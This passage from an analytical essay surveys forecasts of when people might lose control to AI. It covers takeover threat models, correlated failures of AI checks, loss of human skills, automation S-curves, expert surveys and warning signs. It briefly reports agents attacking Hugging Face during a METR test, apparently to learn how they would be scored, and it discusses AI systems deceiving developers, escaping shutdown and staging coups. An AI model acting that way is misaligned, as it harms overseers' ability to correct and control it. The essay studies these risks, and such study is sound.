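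Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining alignment techniques helps only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of those actions get past all three. If the checks all miss the same actions, three are no better than one. This is a particular risk when copies of one model check each other.

People could also switch the systems off and do the work themselves. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population of AI systems to find servers that people couldn't shut down. In an ordinary failure, the more likely problem is that people will have lost the skills to do the work manually, a risk security agencies have warned about.

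In a 1983 abstract quoted in USENIX conference slides, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that automating an industrial process may expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them. The operator often remains responsible for abnormal conditions, and so has to take over when the work is hardest, with little recent practice.

Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can start to decline before automation begins. If a bank expects agents to assess all its loans in five years, it has little reason to train new loan officers now. Manual control is still a strong defence against Christiano's cascade if operators pay for enough staff and practise regularly, though budget cuts could remove it, as in the benefits office example. Manual control is a weak defence against a coup, because the plotter might control the off switch.

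Smaller incidents may not give enough warning either. Karnofsky compares AI systems to a population that mostly avoids revolts it can't win, then rises up quickly when it sees a chance. Christiano worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to accept the drawbacks of depending less on AI.

Perhaps the strongest objection is that AI systems may have no motive to defect. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Developers change a model gradually, so it might learn to do roughly what they want before it is clever enough to deceive them. Karnofsky's essay can't answer this objection, because he assumes the systems are hostile. But people could use AI to stage a coup even if the systems had no motive of their own, and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues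 describe could happen if companies and governments just followed their ordinary incentives.

AI systems can also do serious harm together without seeking power. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

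## When the forecasts would reach those levels

Only *AI 2027* describes AI reaching one of the danger conditions by 2035. The other forecasts either end too soon or measure things that don't show whether people could take back authority.

### The forecasts side by side

The GATE row continues the earlier extrapolation, in which training compute grows tenfold every two years. Its figures are for the end of each year. The fast-scenario row follows the race ending of *AI 2027* at 75% of its original pace. "Empty" means the forecasters give no comparable figure.

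| Forecast | What it counts | Last year covered | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 | Danger condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Decisions and agents | 2030 | At least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | Over 10 billion agents | Empty | None |
| GATE | Tasks AI can do | About 2045 | 10% | 20% | 58% | None by 2035, possibly Karnofsky's in the 2040s |
| Fast scenarios | Authority in particular posts | 2032 | Officials rely on AI, and people lose their last plausible chance of control | A million new robots a month | AI takeover, in March 2032 | Christiano's, in late 2028 |
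| Slow diffusion | Work that AI assists or does | 2034 | Empty | AI assists with 18% of American working hours | About 5% of work automated | None |
| Official targets | Government services in the UAE | 2028 | 50% | Empty | Empty | None |

The slow-diffusion figures come from the expert panel and Acemoglu's ten-year estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion in critical sectors to take decades but don't give a level for any year. The table leaves out Gartner's 80% forecast for 2028 because it is a share of governments, not of decisions.

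GATE's number of digital workers matters for Karnofsky's condition that AI workers rival humanity in number. On this extrapolation, AI can do every task from about 2041. At first it can do the hardest task only by using 100,000 times the usual computing power for each digital worker, or 10^29 FLOP a year. If the computing power for running AI grows as fast as the power for training it, the total would be about 10^36.3 FLOP a year:

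digital workers for the hardest task = 10^36.3 ÷ 10^29 ≈ 20 million

Each year after that, the available computing power would roughly triple, and the amount each digital worker needs would fall by a factor of ten. Digital workers would outnumber the human workforce of 3.6 billion in about 2043. An Epoch AI writer's median estimate for the full automation of remote work, which excludes physical work, was about 20 years away.

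*AI 2027* gives a date for the loss of control as part of its story. The Independent reports that the AI Futures Project's updated model doesn't include a date for AI domination, so the March 2032 date is the original story stretched to a slower pace, not a new forecast.

### How little the 15% figure fixes

A reader might want to extend Gartner's 15% forecast for 2028 into the 2030s. The extension below is an illustration, not Gartner's forecast.

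Technologies often spread along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. On this curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year:

odds = share ÷ (1 − share)

If agents made 1% of decisions at the start of 2025 and make 15% at the start of 2028, the ratio of their decisions to all others rises from about 0.01 to 0.18, or 2.6-fold a year. If that growth continued, the ratio would reach 1 after another 1.8 years, in late 2029, when agents would make half of all decisions. It would reach 9, or 90% of decisions, 4.1 years after the start of 2028, in early 2032.

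If the share was already 5% in 2025, the odds grow only 1.5-fold a year. The curve is then flatter, and the later dates are further away:

| Share at the start of 2025 | Share at the start of 2028 | Highest share agents can reach | Agents make 50% | Agents make 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 100% | Around the end of 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 5% | 15% | 100% | Spring 2032 | Late 2037 |
| 1% | 15% | 60% | Late 2030 | Never |
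| 1% | 3% | 100% | Spring 2037 | Early 2043 |

Nobody has properly measured the starting share in 2025, and a difference of four percentage points in it moves the 90% date by more than five years. Gartner's figure of 0% for 2024 supports the lower starting share. But a count that included older software could start well above 5%, since more than half of British financial firms' uses of AI already involved some automated decision-making in 2024.

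The third row shows the dates if laws or customers reserve 40% of decisions for people. The last row shows the dates if Gartner's forecast is wrong and the share in 2028 is only 3%. If the shares apply to the end of each year instead of the start, every date is a year later.

Even with an accurate curve, a forecaster couldn't say when a danger threshold would be crossed, because none of the four arguments treats 50% or 90% of decisions as the point of no return. The forecaster would have to make two conversions to get from a share of decisions to a dangerous date.

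### From decisions to authority that people can't take back

A forecaster has to estimate when a bank will lose the ability to take its lending back, as well as when it will delegate.

Suppose the bank needs 25 officers to assess 1,000 applications a day by hand, at 12 minutes each. It employs 33, and a tenth of its officers leave each year. If it hands all its lending to agents at the start of 2030 and stops hiring, it will have too few officers during 2032. If it stops hiring at the start of 2027 because it expects agents to take over, it will have too few during 2029, before the 2030 handover. If it replaces everyone who leaves and gives its officers regular practice, it can keep the ability to assess applications by hand indefinitely.

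*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly puts more weight on what people can't do than on what AI can. It argues that human control comes in degrees and differs between individuals and larger groups. For instance, a borrower may be unable to challenge an agent's decision while the bank can still switch the agent off. If people lose control gradually and unevenly, there may be no single date to forecast.

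People can also lose the ability to take back control years before any harm is visible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick, open takeover with weaknesses that build up until an event triggers them. A grid company might lose the skills to run its network by hand in 2031 and find out only during a storm in 2036.

Other requirements could push the date back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that the commonly discussed loss-of-control scenarios require AI systems that can undermine human control and that use this ability. A country could delegate a great deal to systems that lack the ability or have no reason to use it. This is less reassuring about passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising the systems.

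### From the whole economy to a few posts

An economy-wide average of the share of decisions made by agents can suggest a danger date that is too early, because the average can be high while people still hold every critical post. Gartner predicts that agents will resolve 80% of common customer-service issues by 2029. If these issues made up a fifth of all work decisions, they alone would bring the average to 16%, even with no agents in power-grid control rooms or military command.

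In other cases, the average would give a date that is far too late. If AI replaced 5,000 researchers at one AI company, that would be about 0.00014% of the world's workers. Yet in *AI 2027*, the handover of research at one company leads to all the other handovers. In a Redwood Research post about software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one researcher raises their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. The armed units that could carry out a coup might also be too few to change an average noticeably.

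In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how vulnerable 14 sectors were to different AI risks. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. A forecaster could give these sectors more weight than restaurants or farms, though a sector can be vulnerable to fraud or disinformation without having delegated control to AI.

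The two conversions can turn a single forecast about decisions into very different danger dates, as an example with invented delays shows. On the first S-curve, agents make half of all decisions around the end of 2029. If critical posts follow ten years behind the average, and their operators can manage without agents for another five years, the dangerous date would be around the end of 2044. If critical posts are instead two years ahead of the average and their staff have already lost the necessary skills, it would be around the end of 2027, 17 years earlier.

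### Attempts to date the danger

Apart from *AI 2027*, the forecast that comes closest to giving a date for a danger threshold is by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a "self-sufficient" AI population might emerge within five years and is more likely than not to emerge within ten. Such a population would be made up of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. This resembles Critch's condition that automated industries can sustain an economy without people.

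She bases her forecast on personal judgement. She expects companies to automate AI research and the physical production of AI at the same time, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She considered a more direct milestone, when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but found it too unclear what would count as a takeover. She also notes that AI might take over before it is self-sufficient, while it still needs people for physical work.

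In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He points to a delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still hasn't. Robots also have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of machines.

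Lee adds that AI may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the textbooks and machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production limits the growth of AI. More capable systems could also learn by trial and error.

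Lee's objections are better evidence against early AI self-sufficiency than against an early loss of control. He accepts that AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He thinks this would require tens of millions of people to cooperate, and he hopes they would refuse.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation. At "adequacy", AI can keep a sector going without people, even if badly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks that once the production of AI also reached supremacy, every country would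 depend on a fully automated military and AI could easily take over if it wanted to.

#### Surveys of experts

The largest survey measured how likely researchers think loss of control is, but not when they expect it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth survey by AI Impacts, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The question had no deadline, so a researcher who expected disaster in 2030 could give the same answer as one who expected it in 2130.

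Forecasts in the same survey varied widely with the wording of the question. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to a version of the extinction question among people about to attend a Harvard event on the subject.

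Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate how likely each AI risk was to cause different levels of harm by 2030. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons. On average, they gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 9% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. For the concentration of power, the figures were 18% and 11%. But catastrophic harm included a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a country could suffer without losing control of anything.

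The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and 0.08% and 1% if it progresses slowly. These forecasts don't measure loss of control either, because people could lose control without mass deaths.

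The same panel also forecast when a smaller disaster, killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion of damage, might happen. Assuming such an event happens by 2050, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An infrastructure failure could be a warning of Christiano's cascade or an isolated accident that engineers fix.

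#### Forecasting questions and personal estimates

Dates on forecasting websites can be easy to misread when the question assumes that the event happens. On Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), the median date among 161 forecasters was 2036 in December 2024, with the middle half of the forecast between 2029 and 2051. Someone who thought a catastrophe had only a 1% chance of happening could still answer 2036. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), which also assumes the event happens, had a median of 2046 for the last human death, from 66 forecasters.

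The 70 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* gave a median probability of 1% but a mean of 13.2%, so a minority must have given much higher answers.

Christiano has also become more worried about the near future. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). This is close to the condition he described in 2019, but the statement doesn't include a year or a probability.

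International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considered a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

### Signs that would move the dates

Several developments would be good reasons to change the dates:

| What to watch | Reason for an earlier date | Reason for a later date |
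|---|---|---|
| People needed to keep AI running | The number falls towards thousands | Millions remain essential |
| Humanoid robots | They become cheap, durable and numerous | Factories keep pairing specialised machines with people |
| Reliability on long tasks | The 99% time horizon doubles every few months | Only the 50% and 80% horizons grow |
| Decisions without approval | Large loans and grid instructions take effect unreviewed | Agents settle only small, reversible cases |
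| Tests with AI switched off | Operators fail them or stop holding them | Staff keep services running for days |
| Control of armed forces | More units can act without a soldier's consent | Several people must still agree |
| Government limits | Developers face few restrictions | Governments delay or block new models |

Cotra thinks the number of people AI still needs is especially important. She guesses that it is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a hostile AI system might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. She suggests that researchers map which jobs people and machines do at the chipmaker TSMC and in power production, and repeat the exercise over time.

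Lee would pay particular attention to humanoid robots. He expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest. If robotics advanced rapidly but few of the robots were humanoid, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. He would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if there were large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids, even with clumsy hands.

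The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence on coding automation, despite their flaws. But longer horizons wouldn't show that a bank or power company had given up the ability to work without AI, so a forecaster would also need to follow tests of how such organizations operate with AI switched off.

Government restrictions could delay capability and delegation. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. A restriction on one public release might have little effect on the dates in *AI 2027*, though, because OpenBrain uses its best models internally before it sells them.
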